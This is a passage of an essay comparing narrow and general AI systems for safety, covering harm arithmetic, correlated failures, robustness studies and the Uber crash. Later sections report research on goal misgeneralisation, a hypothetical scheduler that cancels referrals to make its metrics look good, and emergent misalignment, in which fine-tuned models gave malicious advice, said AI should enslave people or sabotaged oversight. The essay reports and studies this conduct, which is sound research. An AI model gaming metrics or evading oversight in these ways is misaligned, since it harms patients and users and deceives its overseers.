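All numbers here are illustrative. An organisation has 100 jobs, and ten new situations arise in each every year, making 1,000 in total. It can use 100 narrow systems or one general system. Both options stop safely in half of the new situations, leaving 500. The narrow systems handle 20% of those correctly and mishandle 400, while the general system handles 90% correctly and mishandles 50.

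The general system is then safer unless its average failure is more than eight times as harmful as the narrow systems'. That threshold is the number of cases the narrow systems mishandle divided by the number the general system mishandles, and it varies a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Narrow systems mishandle | General system mishandles | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 400 | 50 | 8 |
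| General system meets twice as many new situations | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Narrow systems stop safely in 95% | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Both stop safely in 95% | 40 | 5 | 8 |

The second row describes an organisation whose staff keep finding new work for the general system. Its breadth brings it 2,000 new situations instead of 1,000, which halves the margin. (The table leaves out the benefits of the extra work.)

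In the third row, the narrow systems handle unfamiliar cases no better than before, but they attempt only 50 of them. This makes them safer than the general system, even if their failures are slightly more harmful. The two would mishandle the same number of cases if the narrow systems stopped safely in 93.75% of new situations.

However, the last row shows that better stopping favours narrow systems only if general systems don't improve in the same way. If both stop safely in 95% of cases, total harm falls by nine-tenths and the ratio returns to eight. Recognising unfamiliar situations can therefore affect total harm more than breadth does, without helping anyone choose between the two kinds of system. That choice depends on whether a narrow system can recognise its limits more reliably than a general one.

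The example also treats stopping as random, which understates how useful it can be. Without any stops, the general system would mishandle 100 of the 1,000 situations. If it stopped in a random half, 50 of those 100 would remain. If its detector instead caught 90 of the 100 with the same 500 stops, only 10 would remain, and $m$ would fall from 10% to 2% although the system had learned nothing new about the jobs. Testers therefore can't assume that $m$ stays the same when the stopping rule changes.

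Stops also do harm, because each one leaves somebody waiting. In the third row the narrow systems stop 950 times a year and the general system 500 times. Suppose a stop does one unit of harm and a mishandled case does $h$ units with either kind of system. The total harm is then $950+40h$ for the narrow systems and $500+50h$ for the general one, so the general system does less harm if $h$ is below 45. That could easily be true of translating leaflets but is unlikely for prescribing drugs.

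### Rare disasters

A ratio of average harms can depend on a single case. Suppose, using the starting figures, that every mishandled case does one unit of harm, except for one case in ten years in which the general system does 5,000. Over the decade, the general system does 5,499 units of harm and the narrow systems do 4,000, even though the general system does only an eighth as much harm as the narrow ones in nine of those ten years.

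Expected harm at least includes the disaster, if someone knows its probability. But even then, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wanted decision-makers to see the whole curve of how likely each level of damage is, and warned that reducing it to one number loses a great deal of information.

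Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find a similar gap in European law. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, without saying how to combine them. If regulators multiplied the two, they could classify an extreme but improbable harm as minimal risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies assessing severity before probability. A regulator who assessed the hundred jobs this way would first consider the worst harm each system could cause, and a narrow system with few permissions would often pass at that stage. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep their safety score out of their overall average, so that good results elsewhere can't hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

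### Failing one at a time or all together

Averages also hide whether failures happen together. Suppose each of the 100 jobs has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, and the failures are independent. The expected number of failures is one a week, and the chance of ten or more in the same week is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{100-k}\approx 7.6\times10^{-8},$$

or about one in 13 million. That is once in 250,000 years.

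Suppose instead that one shared fault has a 1% chance each week of striking all 100 jobs. The average is still one failed job a week, but all 100 would fail together about once every two years. Only 1% of weeks would have any failure, compared with 63% when failures are independent. However, staff can usually cover one failed job by hand, but not a hundred. If harm grew with the square of the number of jobs that failed together, the expected harm per week would be about 2 units with independent failures and 100 with the shared fault.

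A little sharing is enough to produce most of this danger. If a tenth of each job's 1% risk came from a shared fault, the chance of a mass failure would be one in a thousand each week, about 13,000 times the chance with full independence. Nuclear engineers have studied such faults, which they call common cause failures, for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives a tenth as an example of a cautious first assumption. It reports that most of the recent safety studies of nuclear plants had found that these failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

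A hundred copies of one general system share faults, and so do a hundred narrow products built on one base model. Buying from different companies may reduce this problem less than a customer would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

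Even systems with no common parts can fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a flood or a power cut can make many jobs harder in the same week. Suppose this happens one week in ten, and each job has a 10% chance of failing in those weeks and no chance in other weeks. The average risk per job is still 1%, but the chance of ten or more failures in a week is now about one in 18, which is higher than with the shared fault.

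Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on the common analogy between shared faults and a disease that wipes out a region planted with a single crop. They studied mainly hiring, and concluded that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They also argue that a single algorithm may make some faults easier to find and remove, a point that applies beyond hiring. An organisation might need to correct one general system only once, but might have to repeat the correction for each of 100 unrelated systems.

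Separate systems can also fail when they interact. If all 100 interact, there are $100\times 99/2=4{,}950$ pairs. If each pair had a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful miscommunication in a week, that would add about half a failure to the one expected from the jobs themselves. But few organisations would connect every system to every other. If each system interacted with only three others, there would be 150 pairs, which would add about 0.015 expected failures.

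### Rates that nobody can look up

An organisation would struggle to replace any of the illustrative numbers with real ones, because it can count new situations only after they happen and can test in advance only for those someone has imagined.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nuclear and aerospace methods of estimating risk need a list of possible failures, which people can't draw up for the most advanced general-purpose systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that historical data are lacking and that the steps leading to an accident depend on one another in ways that are hard to model. Analysts who estimate each term in $n(1-s)mh$ separately and then multiply them miss this dependence. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody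 can list the possible outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick responded to this kind of objection, which critics had raised against a study of nuclear reactors, by proposing that analysts add a category called "other" to the list of possible accidents and give it a probability like the rest. There is always some evidence about this category, because we know that nothing in it has happened yet. They also noted that every alternative to a reactor has unforeseen accidents of its own, so the existence of such accidents can't settle the choice between them. The same is true of narrow and general AI systems, but the "other" category may be much larger for one kind of system, and the two sides disagree about which.

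Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a clean record is worth. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Being 99% confident of the next 1,000 would take 99,000 failure-free hours, or more than 11 years. A hundred copies of one general system could accumulate those hours in six weeks, whereas each of a hundred different narrow systems would need its own 99,000 hours. This is an advantage for the general system only if hours spent booking appointments are evidence of how reliably it checks prescriptions. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another, and an unforeseen situation is by definition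 a new environment.

The choice of method also gives companies some control over their official risk estimates. Gasiola and colleagues note that someone who equates probability with observed frequency will assign zero probability to any harm that hasn't occurred in the data. A company that used this method could lower its official risk by collecting less data.

According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, being unable to measure a system's risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low. But it makes the comparison much less certain. If the general system might mishandle between 2% and 50% of the 500 cases it attempts, it would make 10 to 250 mistakes, and the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 40 to 1.6.

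Supporters of narrow systems count this uncertainty against general ones. As Relins and Birks observe, researchers could build up evidence about predictive policing tools because each tool had a fixed task, and nothing comparable exists for general systems. An organisation might reasonably prefer 400 failures that it can plan for to 50 that might turn out to be 250. But the 400 is also a guess, based on the assumption that narrow systems mishandle 80% of the unfamiliar cases they attempt, and their test records describe the jobs before conditions changed.

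## Which kind of system copes better with unfamiliar conditions

Researchers can test how a system copes with change by moving it to conditions that its training data didn't include, such as another hospital or a stranger's kitchen, and counting its mistakes. In image recognition, medical scanning, driving and robotics, systems with broad training have mostly made fewer mistakes than systems trained only for the task. Results are mixed for agents that operate phones and computers. These tests measure competence, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a capable system has harmful aims.

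Most of the studies compare a model trained from scratch for one task with a base model that developers adapted to the same task. Both are narrow systems, even if the base model's training was broad. A few studies include a general system without adapting it, but outside image recognition it rarely performs best.

### Image recognition

A model that does well on unusual pictures may simply be better at recognising pictures of every kind. Effective robustness is a measure that allows for this. Researchers test many standard models on both ordinary and shifted pictures, then fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted pictures from its accuracy on the ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

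$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose standard models that score 70% on photographs typically score 40% on sketches of the same objects, and those that score 80% on photographs score 52% on sketches. A new model that scores 80% and 52% has an effective robustness of zero, even though it beats many others on sketches. One that scores 70% and 60% has an effective robustness of 20 percentage points.

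In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. Earlier classifiers had mostly learned from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. CLIP could sort ImageNet's test photographs without training on ImageNet, by matching each picture to the name of a category. It scored 76.2%, the same as a standard specialist model trained on ImageNet. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, the specialist's accuracy fell to 32.6%, while CLIP scored 72.3%. On sketches, the specialist scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. Since the two models tied on ordinary photographs, these gaps reflect how well each handles unfamiliar kinds of images.

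Adapting a model like CLIP to one job can reduce this advantage. When OpenAI's researchers fitted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by about nine points, but its average accuracy on shifted pictures fell slightly. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues at Stanford University tested ways of adapting base models on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, was 2 points more accurate than training only the final layer on familiar pictures, but 7 points less accurate on shifted ones.

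Kumar and colleagues attributed this to the order in which parts of the model learn. The new final layer starts with random values, so its early mistakes cause large changes in the layers below it. Those changes suit the new training pictures but distort how the model represents other kinds of pictures. Training the final layer first and then adjusting the whole model gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted pictures. Specialising a base model can therefore make it less robust, but careful training can prevent much of the loss.

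Vision-language models such as CLIP have kept their lead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many classifiers and found that vision-language models were 14 of the 15 most accurate on shifted pictures. The best scored 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on a large collection of pictures without labels or captions. The paper suggests that language helps in addition to the quantity of data. These are raw accuracies, though, so part of the lead may come from better recognition overall.

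The wording of a request can also affect a general-purpose model's accuracy, which isn't a problem for a specialist that accepts only pictures. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tried several prompts on vision-language models, such as asking for a picture's class or for the label that best describes it, and found that accuracy was very sensitive to the choice.

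### Scans from other hospitals

Hospitals have different scanners, settings and patients, so a program that reads scans well at one hospital may do badly at another. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, studied programs that outline structures such as lesions in medical images. They adapted DINOv2, a base model trained on ordinary photographs, and compared it with two standard specialist designs trained from scratch. The adapted base model did better on every dataset from outside the training data.

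The specialist models did well on images like those they had learned from. With plenty of training data they remained competitive and drew boundaries more precisely. The base model missed small lesions more often. These differences could matter a good deal to patients, since a surgeon may need an exact boundary and a small tumour may be the easiest to treat. A hospital that supplied the training images might reasonably keep the specialist model, while a hospital across the country, whose images may differ, might choose the base model.

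Kutlusan and Li needed to adapt only a small fraction of DINOv2, which fits with Kumar's finding that adjusting a whole model can do damage. How much they needed to adapt depended on the type of medical image, so they recommend choosing the amount by testing on the kind of images the program will be used on.

An adapted base model can also keep its accuracy on data from new sources. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) describes a model for head scans that researchers fine-tuned on data from NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, and then tested without further training on scans from a Long Island hospital and two outside collections. It was about as accurate on those scans as on NYU Langone's. This is encouraging for base models, although it doesn't show how much accuracy a specialist model would have lost.

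In another study, partner hospitals and companies trained base models on their own scans. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that these models did better than models trained from scratch, especially where a partner had little data. This shows that a base model is a good starting point for a hospital with few labelled scans. Because every partner retrained the model locally, it doesn't show that a finished program will work in a hospital it has never seen.

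For a program that has to work in many hospitals, the evidence favours adapting a base model over training a specialist from scratch. It doesn't support using a general chatbot to read scans, because all the successful systems had further training for medical images.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the road was familiar.

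The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, so until the last moments it did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

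According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software didn't assign a goal, such as reaching the other side, to people away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles (63 km) per hour when it hit her.

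Earlier braking could have saved her. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second). Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car covers about 26 metres and slows to about 15 metres per second. It then takes another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres. The sensors had detected her in time, but the software hadn't predicted that she would keep walking.

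A model with broad knowledge of people might have predicted that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. But pedestrians do this every day, so Uber failed to prepare for something foreseeable. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

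A simpler narrow system might have prevented the crash too. The car was a Volvo whose factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Like Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, Uber's braking delay was a precaution that did harm in a case its designers hadn't planned for.

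### Rare events on the road

Recent tests compare specialised driving software with models that can reason in words. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 scenes over two years, including accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. They scored each model's planned path from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0, and leaving the road without crashing scores 1. A sensible path that ignores the driving instruction scores up to 4, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a path like an expert's up to 10.

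| Type of system | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Driving systems that don't reason in words | Epona 2.74, UniAD 3.29, DMAD 3.52 |
| General models with no special driving training | Claude Haiku 4.5 3.57, GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05, Gemini 3.6 Flash 4.18 |
| Driving models that reason in words | AutoVLA 3.13, OneVL 3.91, Alpamayo 1.5 4.69, Alpamayo 2 5.06 |

All three general models beat the driving systems that don't use language, although nobody had trained them specifically to drive. This is some of the best evidence that broad knowledge helps in unusual situations. The two Alpamayo models did even better. They combine language reasoning with driving training, so as products they are narrow systems. AutoVLA is an exception and scored lower than two of the older planners.

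The reasoning itself doesn't seem to explain the advantage. When Wagner and colleagues removed it, Alpamayo 2's score rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10, and OneVL's fell from 3.91 to 3.85. Across the reasoning models they tested, the stated plan and the planned path disagreed at least partly in 50% to 97% of scenes. A model might write that it will slow down and steer left around a closed lane, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. The better scores may come from broader training data, larger models or other differences in design.

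For eight of the ten reasoning models, the written plan was better than the path. When the researchers converted the written plans into paths using a simple model of how a car moves, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 3.57 to 3.89. The Alpamayo models' scores fell because their own paths were already better than their explanations. General models may therefore be able to choose roughly the right action on an unfamiliar road without being good at the detailed steering.

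General models don't always choose the right action, either. *SteerVLA* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small general model, on a construction site scene. The model could roughly describe the scene but struggled to choose what the car should do next, while a model trained for driving worked out how to get round the site. This is only one example, with an older model, but it is consistent with the table.

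The tests used recorded scenes, so other road users couldn't react to the planned path. Even the best average, 5.06, is well below the score for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed. The evidence favours driving models built on broad training, but none of the models reliably drove like an expert in these scenes.

### Robots in new places

A robot's policy is the program that turns its camera images and instructions into movements. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned copies of it for single tasks. They compared each copy with a policy that had learned the same task from scratch. The people judging the trials with real robots didn't know which policy they were watching.

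The team compared fine-tuned copies of the general policy with the specialists on 16 simulated tasks that the general policy had practised. The copies were clearly better on three tasks under normal conditions and better on ten when the team changed the conditions. They were worse on one task in each setting. In a normal test of turning a cup upside down, for example, a fine-tuned robot didn't move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

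Without fine-tuning, the general policy performed about as well as the specialists in simulation, whether or not conditions changed. In eight comparisons on real robots, it matched them in five and did worse in three. The team later found an error in how they had prepared its training data, which may have hurt its performance. Still, the contrast with the fine-tuned version suggests that broad experience helps most when a robot is also trained on the job it will do.

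Other experiments show that the variety of training data matters, as well as the quantity. *π0.5* (2025) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes it had never seen. The researchers trained versions of it on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples constant. Performance in mock homes generally improved as the number of locations grew. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

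*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a later policy, each trained without a fifth of the data. One version lacked the data with the most varied tasks, and the other lacked a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of training data. The full policy often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, and in 60% to 80% at new tasks or familiar tasks on a new type of robot. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time on a robot for which it had no laundry data, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators who were also new to folding shirts with that robot.

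Longer tasks were harder. The policy couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that request, but it could load the air fryer if a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those instructions to train a planner that guided the robot in the person's place.

A policy built from broad training can still fail after a seemingly trivial change. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested two policies adapted from a general robot model on five tasks. Both did well until the researchers swapped the objects' positions, and then both failed every time. An agent with the kind of accurate world model discussed in the theorems above should be able to reach for the same object in a different place.

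Results on new tasks also vary widely between tests. Policies trained on 300 simulated tasks in *RoboCasa365* (2026) completed 0.7% to 4.4% of new tasks that combined several skills. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model that had practised on two simulated tests succeeded in 37.3% of attempts on a third, where the tasks and scenes were new to it. Its base model, before that practice, succeeded in 5.4%. Four other general policies scored between 7.2% and 36.8%.

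The hundred-jobs example assumed that a general system would mishandle 10% of unfamiliar cases and narrow systems 80%. If the general system instead mishandled 30%, about the middle of the range for π0.7's new tasks, it would make 150 mistakes to the narrow systems' 400. It would then be safer only if its average mistake were less than 2.7 times as harmful as a narrow system's, rather than eight times. At the 37.3% success rate, that limit would be about 1.3 times. Failures aren't always harmful, though, since a robot can fail a task just by dropping a spoon.

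*Being-H0.5* (2026) varies the range of tasks more directly. It trained one version of a policy only on a set of 24 kitchen tasks, and another on those tasks and a second set. In simulated kitchens that neither had seen, the specialist succeeded 53.9% of the time and the more general version 53.3%. For robots, then, the evidence strongly favours broad training, but it gives little reason to widen a robot's range of tasks to make it more robust.

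### Agents that use phones and computers

*OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 agents that operate phones and computers by clicking, typing and scrolling. Thirteen were specialised models designed for this work, and nine were general-purpose models whose training included some computer use. Specialised agents took the top eight places in the overall ranking, which covered safety, performance, efficiency and robustness.

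The overall ranking includes speed and cost, which are poor measures of how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. Without those two measures, specialised agents still take the first three places, but the general model GLM-4.5V rises from ninth to fourth.

Robustness in this test means how little an agent's success falls when researchers disturb the screen or the text it receives. The specialised agents had an average rank of 11.0 out of 22 and the general models 12.2, where lower is better. General models coped better with visual disturbances, averaging 9.4 compared with 12.9 for specialised agents, but worse with misleading or irrelevant text, averaging 14.4 compared with 9.5.

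Averaging the agents' success rates shows where the differences arise.

| Condition | Specialised agents: correct actions | General models: correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| Parts of the screen blacked out | 49.4% | 55.7% |
| False message that the task is finished | 57.0% | 50.9% |
| Steps for an unrelated task added | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Naturally occurring problems | 41.1% | 41.4% |

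The false message accounts for much of the specialised agents' advantage with text. It hardly affected these agents on average, but the general models lost about ten points. Wu and colleagues suggest that general models are more likely to follow misleading content because they understand meaning better.

The last row, from the safety tests, is the closest to an unforeseen situation. It covers problems such as sudden pop-ups and lost network connections, which the two groups handled almost equally well. Individual agents differed far more than the groups did. The best specialised agent chose the right action 64% of the time, and the best general one 54%.

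The study mostly disturbed familiar tasks and wasn't designed to test agents on entirely new ones. It also left out models such as GPT-5 that weren't built specifically for computer use. Its results support choosing a specialised agent for routine computer use, especially where speed and cost matter, but they don't show which kind of system would cope better with an unfamiliar program.

### When the unfamiliar case isn't new

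Sketches were new to the specialist trained on ImageNet photographs but probably not to CLIP, because its 400 million pictures from the internet would include a great many sketches. Almost every comparison with a base model has the same problem. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain so many scenes and actions that they can't be certain a task is unseen, even if they never deliberately collected examples of it.

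If a base model can read scans from a new hospital because its training data included similar pictures, patients still benefit. But that advantage will shrink as cases become less like anything on record, and unforeseen situations may be among the least recorded. The tests therefore probably overstate how much broad training would help with the strangest events.

General models are also often larger than specialists and learn from more data, so size could explain some of their success. The two Physical Intelligence experiments kept the amount of data fixed and varied its diversity, and more variety helped in both. Size alone was also a poor guide to robustness in *OS-SPEAR*, where the smallest model in one general family ranked second of all 22 agents and a model four times as large from the same family ranked last. However, the small model's accuracy had less room to fall, because it chose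 the right action only 42% of the time even without a disturbance.

### What an average leaves out

A good median can also hide a few very bad errors. In the driving test, AutoVLA's path was a median of about 8 metres from the expert's, but the average distance was 22 metres, probably because a small number of errors were enormous.

Two systems can even have the same overall score and make different mistakes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested programs that look for bowel injuries in abdominal scans. MedCLIP, a base model, and Team Oxygen, a specialist, both scored 0.64 on a common measure, the chance that a program rates a random injured patient as more likely to be injured than a random uninjured one. Of the 42 injured patients, MedCLIP missed 4 and the specialist missed 25. But MedCLIP raised false alarms for 39 of the 58 uninjured patients, and the specialist for 7.

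Part of this difference may come from the threshold at which each program reports an injury, which a hospital could change. *Beyond Calibration* also attributes base models' limited ability to rule out a bowel injury to other abnormalities in the scans.

The test included a far larger share of injured patients than most hospitals would see. Suppose only 20 in every 1,000 patients had a bowel injury and both programs kept their error rates from the test. MedCLIP would miss about 2 injuries and raise 659 false alarms, while the specialist would miss about 12 and raise 119. MedCLIP would therefore catch 10 more injuries but raise 540 more false alarms, or 54 for each additional injury found. Whether that is safer depends on what happens after a false alarm, because a second look at the scan would do little harm but unnecessary surgery could do a great deal.

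## How much harm each kind does when it fails

The average harm of a failure, $h$ in the earlier formula, depends on what a system does once it goes wrong and on what it can affect. Tests that only count mistakes don't measure this harm. As expected, narrow systems mostly do less harm per failure, but an important part of their advantage comes from limits on access that people could also place on a general system.

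### Failing with the skills intact

Suppose a company trains software to keep a hospital's waiting list short. During training, the only way to shorten the list is to book patients for treatment. A second hospital, whose clinics have different codes, then installs the software and also lets it cancel referrals.

The new codes might confuse the software, so that it books heart patients into the eye clinic. That would be a loss of competence, and patients would complain within days. Or the software might handle the codes correctly but cancel referrals, because that shortens the list faster than treating people. It might start with patients who rarely answer letters, since nobody contests those cancellations. The shrinking list would make the monthly figures look excellent, and the harm could go on for a year.

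Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two kinds of failure. They speak of goal misgeneralisation when an agent scores badly in new conditions because it still acts capably, but towards something other than what its designers rewarded. To decide whether a case qualifies, they compare two explanations of the agent's sequence of moves, $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is a mechanism without one. The case qualifies if the score is low and, on average,

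$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

which means that the moves are more probable if the agent has a goal.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal might be more dangerous than an incompetent one. Incompetence causes accidents, while a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Accidents can kill, as the Uber crash did, but they are usually over quickly. A capable system keeps working towards the wrong result and may get round people who try to stop it.

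### Why the agent ignored the coin

The CoinRun agent that jumped over the coin came from these experiments. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so its designers had specified the goal correctly. But the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so going right earned just as many points and was apparently easier to learn. When the coin was moved, the agent kept its skills and still dodged enemies and obstacles as it went past the coin.

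In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

A success rate can be misleading about failures like these. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidents, in levels where the coin happened to lie in its path. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. With methods that used this internal state to decide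 when to ask for help, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. This supports broad training, since variety helped the agent learn the right goal as well as the right skills.

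However, the training levels have to vary in the right way. The original levels already differed in layout and difficulty, because the game's makers designed it to test how well skills carry over. The agent learned to get through almost any level, but it didn't learn to look for the coin. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that has only memorised a few levels can't get through a new one. Broad training can therefore turn incompetent failures into competent ones if it leaves out the variation that matters. Researchers could add the missing variation here only because they knew what it was.

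The CoinRun agent was also about as narrow as a system can be, so competent failure isn't limited to general systems. But this agent's failure couldn't do any harm, because the agent could only run and jump in a game.

### When one bad habit spreads

Training a language model on a single bad task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, and some said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no malicious answers to the same questions.

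The study's controls help explain the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the request said it was for a computer security class. So the model's conduct changed only when the code seemed to betray the person asking. The version published in Nature in January 2026 reported malicious answers in up to half of cases for some models.

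Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the problem wasn't specific to code. They fine-tuned models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested them with 44 questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

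| Training | Conduct on other questions |
|---|---|
| Good advice in any of the eight fields | No broad misalignment |
| Bad advice in any of the eight fields | Broadly misaligned |
| Bad advice, for a model that never had safety training | Broadly misaligned |
| Rewards for giving bad advice | Broadly misaligned |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | Not broadly misaligned, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
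| Flawed code, then 200 harmless examples | No misalignment left |

Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and people who inspect training data are less likely to notice it. However, these datasets were artificial and consisted entirely of wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used human-written material, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

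Their explanation is that the model had already learned something like a set of characters from the wide range of text in its first training. Some of these characters typically give bad advice, and fine-tuning makes the model behave more like them in general. To test this, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, picked out 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, and turned each one up to see what the model would do. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The most powerful was active for text in the voice of toxic characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and turning it down suppressed such responses in the fine-tuned models.

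Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that some questions elicit emergent misalignment much more than others, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which ones.

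Broad training therefore has a drawback that the older arguments for common sense left out. The text that would have supplied MYCIN's missing knowledge of dehydration is mixed with many stories about poisoners, so a system trained on all of it can also learn about deliberate harm.

### Whether a narrow system could fail this way

If a program that learned only to label chest X-rays were trained on wrong labels, it would mislabel X-rays, which could be very harmful. But it almost certainly couldn't become harmful in unrelated ways, because it hasn't learned about villains it could imitate and has no way to recommend a crime such as bank robbery.

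Narrow products made from general models differ because developers often make them by fine-tuning a base model on examples of one job, which is the process that causes the problem. The model that suggested robbing a bank had in effect been trained as a car-maintenance adviser. If its makers had restricted it to questions about cars, users would never have seen that suggestion, but they might still have received malicious advice about brakes. Limiting a model's tasks therefore reduces the number of places where the change can do harm but does not remove it. The limit could also make the change harder to notice, since a suggestion to rob a bank is a much more obvious warning sign than a recommendation for the wrong brake pad.

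### An attack during a test

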